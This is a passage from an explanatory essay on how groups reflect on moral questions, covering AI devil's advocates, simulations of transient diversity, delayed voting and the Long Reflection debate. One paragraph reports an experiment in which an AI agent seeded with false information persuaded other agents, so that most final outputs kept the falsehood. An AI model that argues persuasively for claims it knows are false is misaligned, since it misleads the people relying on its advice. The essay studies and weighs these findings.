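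These scores don't show whether DCI reaches better moral conclusions. Prakash acknowledges that the judge may also have preferred the smoother prose of a single author. The argument for using the protocol on moral questions is that it records who disagreed and why, for a later group to read. A committee that wants such a record could instead ask a single agent for a minority report, which would take much less computation, but Prakash did not test this.

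### An AI opponent for people

In debates among AI agents, only the agents' views can change. A human group that brings in an AI dissenter hopes to improve its own reflection, and there is far less evidence on whether this works.

In an early experiment that Chun-Wei Chiang and colleagues published in 2024, groups of people made decisions with the help of an AI system's recommendation, while a language model played devil's advocate against either the recommendation or the majority's opinion. The results suggested that arguing against the recommendation could help groups rely on it more appropriately, following it when it was right and overruling it when it was wrong. Measuring this requires knowing the correct answers, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen on a moral question.

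The 2025 study *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* examined 12 groups, each with three senior members and one junior member who might not dare to disagree with them, a problem that moral discussions share. When an AI devil's advocate supplied counterarguments, participants were more satisfied with both the discussion and the decision, especially the junior members. This is encouraging if the goal is for people to feel free to speak, but a group can be satisfied with a decision it reached too early.

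*Can Generative AI help people navigate Radical Moral Disagreements?* (Hohnen-Ford, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes CONSIDER, a University of Oxford prototype in which a person debates an AI opponent on subjects such as abortion, immigration and war. The prototype is based on John Stuart Mill's defence of hearing opposing views. Mill argued that the opposing view may be true or partly true, and that even if it is false, answering it keeps one's own belief from becoming a "dead dogma". The user first explains what she believes, why, and how strongly, and then checks the system's summary of her position. A separate agent writes a profile of someone who disagrees, including their values and the commitments they would not give up. Another agent uses that profile to argue with her. At the end, the system shows her where the two sides agreed and disagreed.

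Writing the opposing profile before the conversation starts is a sensible precaution against the agent giving in. If the agent invented its position as it went along, the user's wording could gradually shape it until she was arguing with a weak version of the other side. Hohnen-Ford and colleagues also refuse to count movement towards the middle as success. Someone who moves from 7 to 4 on a scale of opinion about immigration may have reconsidered, or she may be tired or deferring to a machine that sounds authoritative.

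Nobody has yet tested whether CONSIDER works. Sixteen experts tried it at a seminar in February 2026 and helped identify its risks, but there has been no controlled trial with ordinary users. Hohnen-Ford and colleagues say it is still unclear whether the conversations lead people to reflect or make them more entrenched. Users might treat the exchange as a contest to win, or come to prefer it to arguing with other people.

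### When an AI dissenter is worth having

An AI dissenter's main advantage over a human one is that it can disagree without losing friends or a promotion. It can also make disagreement easier for the people it talks to. Hohnen-Ford and colleagues cite evidence that people fear judgement less when they talk to a chatbot, so a committee member could try out an unpopular view in private before the meeting. An AI dissenter is also always available, which makes it practical to challenge every decision instead of only the ones somebody has time to challenge.

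An AI agent can also speak for people who are not in the room. When Cooper and Velásquez tested models without special instructions, 15–31% of answers, depending on the model, described a dilemma as if at most one person had a stake in it. Telling the models to list everyone affected, and what each stood to lose, reduced this to about 1% or less. But naming the patient's wife is much easier than knowing what she would say. An agent that speaks for her draws on its training, and Hohnen-Ford and colleagues worry that such agents offer a narrow range of moral views that looks like a wide one, so the hospital committee should ask her directly if it can.

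Separate AI runs are less independent than they look because they share training, which is a particular problem when a group already relies on AI for advice. If the adviser and the dissenter are the same model with different instructions, the dissenter may overlook the same considerations as the adviser. A model from another company is a better choice, though it may still have some of the same blind spots.

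An AI dissenter may also be persuasive when it is wrong. Wan and colleagues gave one agent in a group false information and an opposing position, while the other agents had true but incomplete facts. In fully connected groups, 58.9% of final outputs contained the falsehood, although GPT-4.1 had recognised all of these falsehoods when given the whole article. Groups that adopted a falsehood early got rid of it only 12.6% of the time. These groups were made up of AI agents, and people might do better or worse. Still, a committee that asks an AI agent for the strongest case against its view should check the factual claims separately, because the agent's job is to make that case sound good. The committee can't check the moral part of the argument in the same way. It can only ask its members later, when the agent is no longer arguing for the conclusion, whether they still accept it.

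All of these experiments used models older than the leading ones of late 2026. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash answer without the extended reasoning that newer models use, and Sachdeva and van Nuenen call them outdated. Prakash switched extended reasoning off, Sela used small, old models, and CONSIDER runs on Llama-3. The most recent models were Gemini 3 and Qwen 3.5, which Wan and colleagues included, and GPT-5.4 nano and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which Cooper and Velásquez used. Newer models may keep more facts and weigh objections instead of giving in to them, but they may also argue better for false views. The figures for conformity and lost facts differ so much between models that we can't assume they hold for a new one. The point about the forced vote depends less on the model, because agreement is uninformative under any procedure that nearly always produces it.

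For now, the safest way to use an AI dissenter is early and in private. Each member of a committee could write down her view, ask an AI agent for the best objections to it, and bring the ones she can't answer to the meeting. Because those objections trouble her, they should be harder to dismiss than a machine's role-played ones. No experiment described here has tested this, but it avoids two known problems, since members commit to a view before anyone has spoken and the agent has no group to conform to.

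## How much diversity should a reflecting group have, and for how long?

A dissenter gives a group one opposing view. Someone setting up an ethics committee could go further and choose members who start with different views, so that they examine several options before they settle. But if they never agree, the committee has no conclusion to act on. It needs transient diversity, which means differences in view that last long enough for the members to test the options and then give way to agreement. Most of the research on how to achieve this is about scientists, and much of it consists of computer simulations.

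### How four researchers can abandon a better treatment

*The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (Zollman 2007) describes four medical researchers who can use an old treatment or a new one. They know how well the old one works, so they learn only by testing the new one, which is in fact better. At the start, A thinks the probability that the new treatment is better is 0.33, B thinks it is 0.49, C 0.51 and D 0.66. Each uses the treatment she thinks is better, so only C and D test the new one.

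Both get disappointing results. All four agree that such a result has a probability of 0.4 if the new treatment is better and 0.6 if it is worse. By Bayes' rule, each researcher multiplies her odds that the new treatment is better by 0.4/0.6, or 2/3, for every disappointing result she hears about. D's odds were 0.66 to 0.34, or about 1.94. After two results they are 1.94 × (2/3)² ≈ 0.86, a probability of 0.46. A, B and C end at probabilities of 0.18, 0.30 and 0.32.

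All four now prefer the old treatment. Nobody will test the new one again, so they will get no further evidence that could change their minds. They have reached a premature fixed point, although each reasoned correctly from what she knew. Two disappointing results will occur 16% of the time even when the new treatment is better, so this didn't take extraordinary bad luck. If D had not heard about C's result, she would have been at 0.56 and run another test.

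Zollman then simulated larger groups in which each member saw only her own results and those of the people she was linked to. In a complete network everyone was linked to everyone else, while in a cycle each member was linked only to her two neighbours. Over 10,000 runs for each network and group size, the cycle was more likely to find the better option, but the complete network was much faster. He also tried every possible network of three to six people. Among the networks of six, those with fewer links were generally more reliable, because a run of bad luck misled only the few people who heard about it. Reliability varied only between about 80% and 90%, though, and a small improvement sometimes took much more time. Zollman warns that the absolute rates depend on the payoffs he chose.

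Something similar happened in research on stomach ulcers. From the late nineteenth century, some doctors suspected bacteria and others blamed stomach acid. In 1954, a gastroenterologist named Palmer looked at biopsies from more than 1,000 patients, found no bacteria living in the stomach, and convinced most researchers to drop the bacterial theory. His stain showed the relevant bacterium poorly. Robin Warren and Barry Marshall revived the theory around 1980 and won a Nobel Prize for it in 2005. Wu and O'Connor (2022), in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, suggest that if fewer people had heard of Palmer's study, some researchers might have kept investigating bacteria and confirmed the theory sooner.

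That may be so, but the ulcer case also shows that poor communication can do harm. The Greek doctor John Lykoudis treated ulcer patients with antibiotics from 1958, by all reports very successfully. While Palmer's results had reached too many people, Lykoudis could not get his published, and the authorities eventually fined him.

In 2010, Zollman also tried to stop simulated scientists from abandoning a theory too early by giving them extreme starting beliefs. A scientist who begins almost certain of a theory keeps testing it despite a run of bad results, and her colleagues can learn from her tests. Limited communication and extreme beliefs each helped alone, but combining them worked worse than using either one. Scientists who needed a lot of evidence to change their minds received very little, so their disagreement never ended. If the same holds for moral reflection, a committee whose members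 arrive with firm convictions should talk more.

### Problems with many peaks

The researchers in Zollman's model choose between separate options, but a moral position often has parts that depend on one another. For example, a hospital setting a policy on assisted dying has to decide whether patients must wait before their request is granted and whether two doctors must approve it. A waiting period may protect patients if one doctor can approve a request alone, but it may be cruel if two doctors have already agreed.

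Researchers represent such problems as rugged landscapes, most often with the NK model, which they borrowed from biology. A solution is a string of N yes-or-no choices, so ten choices give 1,024 solutions. The value of each choice depends on K of the others. A peak is a solution that no single change can improve. If K is zero, there is only one peak, and anyone who improves one choice at a time will reach it. As K grows, there are more peaks of different heights, and a person who changes one choice at a time gets stuck on the first one she reaches, like Freivogel and Cacean's local searchers.

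Members of a group can also copy one another. Copying can help someone leave a poor solution, but it can also lead everyone to the same one. Wu and O'Connor describe simulations by Lazer and Friedman in which less connected groups found better solutions but took longer. Derex and Boyd found something similar when they gave teams of six people a task in which later inventions built on earlier ones. Teams whose members all saw every innovation failed to reach the most advanced technologies, while less connected teams reached them much more often. In another experiment, however, Mason and Watts found that groups with few links were generally worse at solving problems.

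Jingyi Wu has found a way to preserve variety without restricting communication. She simulated pairs of communities with 100 members each and gave both the same problem, starting solutions and links between members. Members of the first community copied the best solution they could see, while members of the second copied a randomly chosen solution that was better than their own. The second community was slower but ended with better solutions on average, and its results held up much better when members had many links. Its rule was less reliable when members copied in every round, because they had too little time to improve what they had copied.

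On an ethics committee, this would mean letting each member move to any position she finds better than her own, instead of asking everyone to move to the current favourite. Nobody would have to adopt a view she thinks worse, unlike the reflector in the promise example, who had to do so before she could escape. But members would be tempted to leave the exploring to others. When Wu mixed members who copied the best solution with members who copied any better one, those who copied the best scored higher early on and still shared in the final result.

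Smaldino and colleagues argue in *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* that many seemingly unrelated devices, such as reluctance to change one's mind, errors in communication and sparse networks, improve a group's solutions in the same way, by making diversity last longer. All of them also slow the group down. The exceptions to this benefit are mostly problems simple enough to solve by trial and error, and teams whose members want different things. People on an ethics committee often want different things, so the second exception may cover much of moral reflection.

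### Does diversity beat ability?

In 2004, Lu Hong and Scott Page proved that a group of diverse problem solvers can outperform a group of the best ones. In *Diversity and expertise in binary classification problems*, Duijf calls this "diversity trumps ability" result a cornerstone of the case that democratic theorists and others make for diversity.

In a small invented example, four policies are worth 1, 2, 3 and 4 points. Ruth can get to the best policy from either of the two worst, but she sees no way to improve the policy worth 3. Omar can improve only the policy worth 3, and he gets from it to the best one. Over all four starting points, Ruth averages 3.75 and Omar 2.75. Two people who think exactly like Ruth still average 3.75, because they get stuck in the same place. Ruth and Omar together always reach 4, because he can improve the policy where she gets stuck.

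Hong and Page's theorem has three main conditions. No kind of problem solver reaches the best solution from every starting point, a single kind has the highest average score, and for every solution except the best, someone in the pool can improve on it. When a very large number of people are drawn from such a pool, many of them think alike. The top scorers will all be of the ablest kind, so they will get stuck in the same places. A large enough random group will almost certainly include every kind, so someone in it can improve on any solution short of the best.

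The mathematician Abigail Thompson objected in 2014 that Hong and Page's theorem is close to trivial. Its conditions guarantee that a group containing every kind of solver succeeds, and the ablest group fails only because its members are identical. She also argued that the random groups in Hong and Page's simulations did well because they were random, not because they were diverse. Defenders replied that every theorem follows from its assumptions, and that this one is useful because it identifies when diversity helps. In 2019, the philosopher Daniel Singer argued that diversity does explain the simulated groups' success. Patrick Grim and colleagues found that the result is sensitive to how random the problem landscape is. If skill on one problem carries over to the next, a group of experts can do better than a random group.

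Thompson's objection is strong enough that nobody should cite the theorem as proof that diverse committees outperform able ones. But the theorem's last condition is a useful test of a real committee. A group of Athenian slave owners could include a general, a merchant and a poet and still be unable to give up the view that slavery is just, because none of them can see anything wrong with it. The theorem also assumes that all the solvers rank the solutions in the same way, so they recognise an improvement when someone offers it. On a moral question, one member might think another's improvement makes things worse.

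### Why the measured benefits are mixed

Sulik, Bahrami and Deroy, in *The Diversity Gap*, report that studies in psychology and the behavioural sciences sometimes find that diversity helps groups, but often find no effect or a negative one. They think this is partly because of the tasks chosen, and that diversity is most useful for complex, creative problems with several stages, especially while people are still posing the problem and coming up with hypotheses. The NOMIS Foundation, which supports Deroy's research, adds that most studies of collective intelligence use well-defined tasks such as logic puzzles, pub quizzes and yes-or-no forecasts, where all that matters is knowing the right answer.

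Simulations give this explanation some support. Pöyhönen (2017), in *Value of cognitive diversity in science*, found that a mixture of learning methods helped a simulated community only on sufficiently difficult problems. In *Tolerance to failure unleashes the benefits of cognitive diversity*, simulated groups with different learning strategies had an advantage only if their members tolerated failure. Still, anyone who likes diversity could explain away a disappointing experiment by saying its task was too simple. The explanation would be more convincing if researchers classified tasks before running the experiments and then found benefits only where they had predicted them.

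If Sulik and colleagues are right, an ethics committee needs variety most when it decides what question to ask and which considerations are relevant. A committee that asks only whether a patient is competent to refuse treatment may never consider whether he is refusing because he fears being a burden. Adding someone who would raise that question just before the final vote would help much less than including them from the start.

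### What variety costs

*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock and colleagues, 2017) criticises Zollman's advice to communicate less. Nearly every simulated community solves an easy problem, so withholding results gains little. Withholding results can help with hard problems, but good evidence on them is scarce, and scientists have to do without useful results for a long time. Real communities usually can't tell which kind of problem they face. Rosenstock and colleagues conclude that Zollman's more general finding, that temporary variety helps, does hold across many models. In a survey of the wider field, Zollman (2025) also writes that there is no simple relation between network structure and belief.

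Another danger is that temporary disagreement becomes permanent. Wu and O'Connor describe simulations in which mild confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that fits one's beliefs, helped a group by keeping its members from abandoning theories too soon. Stronger bias split the group into camps that each considered only evidence for its own view. Moderate distrust between two social groups also improved learning in one model, but distrusting whoever disagreed was harmful and could lead to lasting polarisation.

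Interested parties can also exploit disagreement. Tobacco companies funded research on asbestos to raise doubts about whether smoking was a main cause of lung disease. Wu and O'Connor cite work by Holman and Bruner showing that when scientists use a variety of methods, a company can influence research without corrupting anyone, by funding those whose methods tend to give results it likes. Similarly, a meat company could give grants to philosophers who sincerely doubt that animals have rights, and then tell legislators that the experts are divided. It would be hard to object to any one of those philosophers, but the company's money would make the debate last longer and look more evenly balanced.

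### Which devices are practical and fair?

Wu and O'Connor reviewed the devices that keep variety alive in simulations and asked whether a real scientific community could and should use them.

| Device | How it keeps options open | Wu and O'Connor's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Funding unpopular research | Some scientists keep testing options that most think worse | Promising |
| Demographic diversity | It weakens conformity and may bring in new hypotheses | Promising, with little risk |
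| Limiting communication | Misleading results reach fewer people | Usually not worth the harm |
| Stubbornness and confirmation bias | Scientists stay with a theory through bad results | Mild forms can help, but promoting them is risky |
| Ignoring marginalised colleagues | The dominant group gets less evidence and so explores for longer | Unjust and harmful; promote these colleagues' work instead |
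| Companies keeping research secret | Other scientists get less evidence and so explore for longer | Require companies to share, perhaps after a delay |

Wu and O'Connor favour funding because it comes closest to how a sensible gambler would treat several slot machines, mostly playing the one that seems best and occasionally trying another. A funder can likewise give most of the money to promising research and a little to the rest. When experts disagree about what is promising, the funder can reject clearly inadequate proposals and hold a lottery among the others. They also suggest compensating scientists who take on unpopular research, because those scientists are less likely to get credit for a discovery.

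Limiting communication can still be worthwhile for a short time. Four teams on the Event Horizon Telescope project made images of a black hole separately before comparing them, so that one team's mistake could not spread to the others. The images were similar, which made the researchers more confident in them.

An ethics committee rarely has grants to give, but it can set aside meeting time for a view that most of its members think is wrong. In one respect this is easier than in medicine, because a committee can explore a view by arguing about it without acting on it, while doctors may not give patients a treatment they have good reason to think is worse. But argument alone can hurt people. A disabled member may have to listen to a colleague argue that lives like hers are not worth prolonging, and the committee should ask whether it will learn enough to justify putting her through that.

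### When members disagree about what success is

Zollman's researchers can see whether a patient recovers, and they agree on how strongly each result counts. Some questions that matter to ethics can be tested in a similar way. For example, a trial could show whether paying kidney donors increases the number of kidneys donated. But it couldn't settle whether the payment wrongs the donors, and people who disagree about that may also disagree about what would count as evidence.

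Part of Zollman's mechanism may apply to moral views anyway. When everyone abandons a view, nobody develops the arguments for it, so it keeps looking weak. One influential refutation could lead people to abandon a moral view too early, as Palmer's study did with the bacterial theory. This is only an analogy, and the simulations don't show how often this happens to moral views.

*Can Scientific Communities Benefit from a Diversity of Standards?* (Michelini and Osorio, 2025) simulates scientists who can disagree about what a good solution is, which makes the model closer to ethics. Michelini and Osorio call this evaluative diversity. They used an NK landscape but let different scientists score the same solution differently. A number d, from 0 to 1, set the probability that the group would disagree about any one element of the scoring. The scientists (30 in the main simulations) improved their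 own solutions and copied others, always by their own standards. Michelini and Osorio measured a group's success by how highly its members, on average, rated the solutions they ended up with.

When everyone had the same standards, groups with few links between members did better in the long run, as in earlier simulations. When standards differed, members did best if everyone was linked to everyone else and reported the ideas they had tried and rejected as well as those they had adopted. For example, a hospital committee member who cares only about patients' health might consider letting patients name a friend to make decisions for them, then drop the idea because it would not improve their health. If she mentions it anyway, a colleague who cares more about autonomy may find that it meets his standards.

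With full sharing, groups with a d above about 0.3 did better than groups with uniform standards and few links. This threshold depends on the settings, so it is not a target for real committees. At d = 0.3, for example, the diverse group did better if a disputed element could attract up to ten opinions, but worse if it could attract only two. The diverse groups also needed time, and were behind the groups with uniform standards for roughly the first 30 to 40 rounds.

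Success in these simulations differs somewhat from what an ethics committee needs. Each scientist can keep the solution she likes best, while a hospital has to adopt one policy for everyone. The scientists also never revise their standards, although people who reflect on moral questions often do. And a member can be fully satisfied while holding terrible standards, as would the man in Kelly and McGrath's example who thinks random killing is required.

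Michelini and Osorio also tested what happens if one standard is correct and the others are mistaken. Diverse groups then never did better than uniform ones. But Michelini and Osorio chose the correct standard at random from those held within each group, so a uniform group always had the correct one. The test therefore left out the case a moral realist should worry about most, a uniform group with a false standard. A realist would say that Aristotle's contemporaries could have formed such a group. She can't assume that her own committee has the correct standard, so this result doesn't justify keeping people with different moral standards off it.

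For an anti-realist, different standards may all be legitimate, so the results apply more directly. But she has to accept that members may never agree, however well they search. If their values are under-defined or differ, they may do better to negotiate a policy each can live with than to keep looking for one they all think best.

### What a diversity requirement should specify

A rule that a committee must be "diverse" should specify the kind of diversity, because otherwise the committee can easily satisfy it without reflecting any better. The theorem's last condition suggests that for each view the committee is likely to favour, at least one member should be able to see what might be wrong with it. She may see this because she starts from different moral commitments, reasons differently, or has lived with the consequences of the policy. Demographic diversity makes this more likely but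 does not guarantee it, just as using several AI models does not guarantee that their mistakes will differ. Members need not declare everything about themselves. Peters argues that in one common kind of scientific group, full knowledge of less visible differences, such as members' religion or politics, is likely to make the group reason worse.

The rule should also cover who selects the members. A chair who picks them may choose people whose disagreement she finds comfortable, just as reviewers of grant proposals tend to prefer familiar ideas. Instead, people who hold a minority view could nominate someone to represent it. Another option is to screen candidates for basic competence and then draw lots, although Wu and O'Connor note that screening can introduce racial disparities. In either case, candidates should disclose who pays them, and nobody with a financial stake in the outcome should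 help choose them.

A group needs a minimum number of members who hold minority views, because random selection alone often misses those views. If one person in ten holds a view and a committee draws 12 members at random, there is a 28% chance that nobody on the committee holds it and only a 34% chance that at least two people do. One reserved seat ensures that the committee hears the view. A second gives its holder an ally and makes it harder for the others to dismiss the view as one person's eccentricity. The experiments on dissent make it plausible that even one sincere opponent helps a good deal, but neither they nor the simulations identify a best number. As with appointed dissent, the reserved seats should go to views that deserve a serious advocate.

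Finally, the rule should say when the special protection for minority views ends. It could last until someone who holds each view has made the best case for it and the rest of the committee has answered in writing, or until a fixed number of meetings has passed. Members could still disagree after that, but the committee would no longer have to reserve seats or time for a view that had persuaded nobody. The limit should be longer when the question has many connected parts or a mistake would be hard to undo, and shorter when people are suffering under the current policy. If members still disagree at the end because their standards differ, the committee can adopt a policy by vote and record the other conclusions beside it.

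## Does slowing down commitment lead to better conclusions?

A committee with the right mix of members can still waste it by adopting the first sensible proposal. The psychologists Arie Kruglanski and Donna Webster argued in 1996 that people often prefer a definite answer to continued uncertainty, and that tiredness, noise and deadlines strengthen this preference. Someone who feels it strongly seizes on an early answer and then freezes, fitting later information around that answer. If Kruglanski and Webster are right, a group should slow down before it settles on an answer, because later meetings will mostly help its members defend the one they have.

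A group can slow down in four ways. It can discuss the problem before anyone proposes a solution, put off the first vote, keep its members apart for part of the time, or act on its conclusion in stages, starting with steps it can undo.

### Holding back proposals and votes

Norman Maier, who studied group problem-solving, advised groups to discuss a problem thoroughly before suggesting any solutions. In one of his exercises, a foreman wants each of three workers to stay at the job he does fastest, while the workers prefer to rotate because the jobs are boring. If a group begins by asking whether to rotate, it reduces the problem to a choice between two sides. In a 1960 experiment, Maier and Richard Hoffman had groups agree on a solution and then solve the same problem again. The second solutions tended to be better, and more of them served both the foreman's aim and the workers'. This supports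 Maier's advice only indirectly, because the groups reconsidered the problem after agreeing on a solution instead of holding back proposals at the start.

The exercise is closer to a moral question than most laboratory tasks, since people with different interests have to live with the result. But Maier counted a solution as good if it combined the two sides' aims, and a compromise can be morally wrong. A law that freed half of each owner's slaves would also have combined two sides' aims. It's also hard to describe a moral problem without hinting at a solution. For example, if a hospital committee asks how much longer it should prolong a patient's suffering, the wording already suggests that treatment should stop.

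The best-known evidence on delaying a vote comes from *Inside the Jury* (1983), in which Reid Hastie, Steven Penrod and Nancy Pennington showed a filmed re-enactment of a murder trial to 69 mock juries of 12 people. Some juries voted early, and their members then mainly argued for a verdict and picked out the evidence for it. Others went through the evidence first, tried to agree on what had happened, and voted late. The late voters took longer and examined the evidence more thoroughly. However, the juries chose when to vote, so careful jurors may just prefer to vote late. The researchers did control how many jurors had to agree, and juries that needed only eight or ten votes were more inclined to vote early than juries that had to be unanimous. This suggests that a rule can change how a group deliberates.

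Asking members to write down their views before anyone speaks helps a committee find its sincere dissenters. The committee can do this and still delay the vote if the chair collects the written views without announcing the count. Some members may stick to what they wrote anyway, but they won't have defended it in public.

### Working apart and meeting at intervals

In *How intermittent breaks in interaction improve collective intelligence*, Bernstein, Shore and Lazer (2018) gave groups of three people a map of 25 cities and asked each person to find the shortest route through all of them. People easily get stuck on this problem because many routes can't be shortened by any small change, even though a shorter route exists. Everyone had 17 rounds to improve their route. Depending on the group, members saw each other's routes every round, every third round, or never. A second set of trials also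 let people save their best route so far and reload it with one click.

| When members saw each other's routes | Trials in which the group found the shortest route | Different routes tried per group | Trials in which the group found it when members could save their best route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every round | 33.3% | 21.4 | 39.1% |
| Every third round | 48.3% | 27.5 | 39.3% |
| Never | 44.1% | 30.5 | 38.1% |

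Groups with occasional contact found the shortest route significantly more often than groups with constant contact, but not significantly more often than isolated groups. Their average route was clearly shorter than that of the isolated groups. Groups with constant contact had a similarly good average because people with poor routes copied better ones.

The person with the best route in the group also made her biggest improvements in the rounds when she saw the others' routes. After two rounds apart, their routes were worse than hers overall but contained correct sections that hers lacked. Similarly, a committee member with the best overall policy on assisted dying could take a safeguard from a colleague's worse one.

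When people could save their best route, they lost most of the advantage of working apart. They reloaded the saved route and tried 20–29% fewer different ones. A committee that keeps returning to one draft report could have the same problem, and its members might do better to write separate drafts from scratch. This is a guess, because writing a report is a different task from finding a route.

On a moral question, the experiment's result about average answers may matter more than its result about the best answer. Anyone can measure a route, so a group needs only one member to find the shortest. An ethics committee has no such measure, and its members may not recognise an excellent view when one of them reaches it, so the quality of ordinary members' views matters a great deal. But the analogy is weakest for averages, because people in the experiment improved their routes by copying shorter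 ones, while a committee member who copies a colleague may only be copying someone confident.

Extra time by itself may do little. *Not Too Long, Not Too Short* (2024) describes two studies of people writing short comments on an online discussion platform. The first, with 100 participants, found an optimal time for reflection before writing. The second, with 72 participants, tested four interface changes that encouraged people to reflect for about that long. Participants reflected for longer, but the quality of deliberation may not have improved. Opinion comments, like moral views and unlike routes, can't be checked against a known answer. The studies covered only minutes of reflection, though, and someone might well use a month differently.

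### Accepting worse views early

Time apart helped the route-finders because they kept trying routes that were not yet as good as the best one they had seen. Simulated annealing, named after the slow cooling of heated metal, applies the same idea on a schedule. At each step, the program picks a small change at random. It makes the change if it is an improvement. If the change makes things worse by an amount Δ, the program makes it with probability e^(−Δ/T), where T is called the temperature. The temperature starts high, so the program accepts most changes for the worse at first, and falls until the program accepts almost none.

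In the promise example, the reflector stuck at 0.70 had to accept a fall of 0.10 to escape. At a temperature of 0.2, she would accept it 61% of the times she considered it. At 0.05, she would accept it 14% of the time, and at 0.01, about once in 22,000 times, so she may never escape if she lowers the temperature too fast.

In *Cooling Schedules for Optimal Annealing* (1988), Bruce Hajek worked out how slowly the temperature must fall. Suppose the temperature at step k is c/log(1 + k), using natural logarithms. The depth of a trap is the smallest loss a searcher must accept to get from it to something better. Hajek proved that the probability of being at a global optimum tends to one as k grows if and only if c is at least the depth of the deepest trap that is not itself a global optimum. The promise table contains one such trap, with a depth of 0.10.

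A simplified case shows why there is a sharp threshold. Suppose the only way out of a trap is to accept a single loss of size d, and the searcher considers it at every step. With Hajek's timetable, she accepts it at step k with probability (1 + k)^(−d/c). If c equals d, her chances of accepting it are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. The probability that she is still stuck after k steps is then 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 and so on, which equals 1/(k + 1) and shrinks towards zero. If c is half of d, she becomes cautious more quickly. Her chances are then 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, and the probability that she is still stuck stays above one half however long she searches.

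The guarantee requires very slow cooling. If the deepest trap requires c = 2, the temperature takes about 22,000 steps to fall to 0.2 and about 485 million to fall to 0.1. At one step per second, that is about six hours and 15 years, respectively, and reaching 0.05 would take about 7.5 billion years. Engineers therefore usually cool faster and give up the guarantee.

People reflecting on moral questions cannot use the theorem, even if they are patient. To choose c, they would have to know how deep their worst trap is, which means knowing how bad a view must look before it leads to a better one. Anyone who knew that would already know most of the way out. The theorem also assumes that the scoring stays fixed, but a person's standards may change while she tries out a view. Finally, a program does no harm by passing through a bad state, but a government that tried out a cruel policy would hurt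 people.

A weaker lesson does carry over. More time doesn't help a group that rejects every step that looks worse, so a committee that has decided to wait should spend its early meetings developing views that most members think are mistaken, and apply stricter standards later.

### Taking the reversible steps first

A group that has to act before it has finished thinking can begin with steps it could undo. In intensive care, for example, doctors and relatives who disagree about treatment sometimes agree to continue it for a few days and then review it. Continuing leaves both choices open, while stopping usually cannot be undone.

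The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher gave the general argument for waiting in a 1974 paper on whether to develop wild land. If development is irreversible and we expect to learn more about its costs, the chance to use that knowledge has a value of its own, which we lose by developing now. This holds even for someone who does not mind risk.

Suppose a town could build a dam that would flood a valley where a minority buries its dead. The council thinks there is a 70% chance that, on reflection, it would consider the dam justified, making it worth 10 points, and a 30% chance that it would consider the dam a serious wrong, worth −20. Building now has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1, so it seems slightly better than not building. Now suppose that waiting a year would reduce the dam's benefit by one point but show the council which view it would hold. It would then build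 only if it considered the dam justified, so waiting has an expected value of 0.7 × 9 = 6.3.

The council will probably not learn this for certain. Suppose that after a year of reflection it has either settled the question completely or learned nothing. If it has learned nothing, the delay has used up the dam's small expected benefit, leaving zero. Waiting is still better than building now if the chance of settling the question is more than about one in six. But if people in the town are ill for lack of clean water and each year of delay subtracts nine points, waiting is worth at most 0.7 and the council should build.

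No experiment described here has tested whether groups that commit in stages reach better moral conclusions. The argument for committing in stages depends on arithmetic and on the council's estimate of what it would learn. An anti-realist can accept this argument because it refers only to what the council would later think. But it gives her little reason to wait if the council's values are under-defined on this point. A realist must also assume that the council's later view is more likely to be true than its present one.

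Even if decision-makers can reverse a stage, it may have irreversible effects on other people. When Britain abolished slavery in most of its colonies in 1834, it made most of the freed people work for their former owners as unpaid "apprentices". Parliament could change this arrangement, which ended in 1838, but the apprentices could not get those four years back.

### A million years of philosophy

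The most ambitious proposal for delay, Toby Ord's Long Reflection, covers all of humanity. Ord divides the future into three phases in *The Precipice* (2020), which Robin Hanson's *Long reflection is crazy bad idea* (2021) quotes at length. Humanity first makes its own destruction very unlikely, then reflects on what it really wants, and only after that tries to achieve its potential. Ord says humanity should be sufficiently confident about its broad aims before each step that might lock in the course of the future, such as redesigning human biology.

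*Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) collects interviews with William MacAskill. In one, he imagines ten billion people spending 10,000 years debating what is valuable, and in another he suggests a million years. One of his reasons is that we are probably making moral mistakes as serious as Aristotle's defence of slavery. He also thinks delay would sacrifice little, and compares it to thinking before choosing a career. If humanity survives for a billion years, 10,000 years is the same share of that time as 48 minutes is of an 80,000-hour career.

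MacAskill wants humanity to commit to as little as possible during this time and to promote only what looks good on almost any moral view, such as better knowledge of the world and a greater ability to empathise. AI systems could supply arguments, but people would at first judge for themselves what is right, and might gradually hand those judgements over to AI. He says it would be reckless to tell an AI system to work out what is right and then do it. If well-informed people still disagreed after all that time, he would become more doubtful that there is a moral fact to find, and would consider a compromise in which different parts of civilisation pursue different values.

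### Could humanity wait that long?

Felix Stocker objects in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* (2020) that humanity could not begin the reflection without first making many of the major decisions it was meant to postpone. Ending the risk of nuclear war might require a world government or one dominant power, and people might have to enhance their own intelligence or live far longer before they could carry out the reflection. Anyone who expects to gain by settling space first also has a reason to break the agreement to wait, and the more likely somebody is to break it, the less everyone else gains by keeping it. Stocker thinks only authoritarian institutions could stop people from breaking it.

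Ord would reply that existential security needs much less than that. He favours only the binding rules needed to keep one or two countries from endangering everyone. But this answers Stocker only on extinction. Hanson argues that preventing irreversible change in general would take far more control than preventing a nuclear war, because many small choices by many people add up within decades to changes that would be extremely hard to reverse.

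A defender of the proposal can answer that it only needs to stop changes that nobody could reverse even in principle, not those that are just very hard to reverse. This makes the proposal easier to carry out but also weaker. If we count a change as reversible however hard it would be to reverse, almost nothing except extinction is irreversible, and the proposal would allow nearly everything it was meant to postpone.

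Hanson's most troubling objection is that the wait might never end. People who grew up in an unchanging world of moral debate might come to think such a world ideal. If ending the debate required a strong consensus, a small group could keep it going forever, and a policy meant to prevent lock-in would have caused it. Giving a single dissenter on a committee a veto is dangerous for the same reason.

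Waiting could also make people worse at thinking. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* argues that trade, engineering and even war punish people who misunderstand the world, and so reward careful reasoning that is also useful in philosophy. If growth stopped, it says, people could gain only at each other's expense and would use moral arguments mainly to claim a larger share. The essay doesn't show that this would happen. It points to universities as a place where beliefs spread without being tested against results, but that comparison is contestable, and competition has often rewarded convenient moral views, including among slave traders. Still, the objection reveals a gap in the case for delay, because conditions that give people more time to reflect could also change how well they do it.

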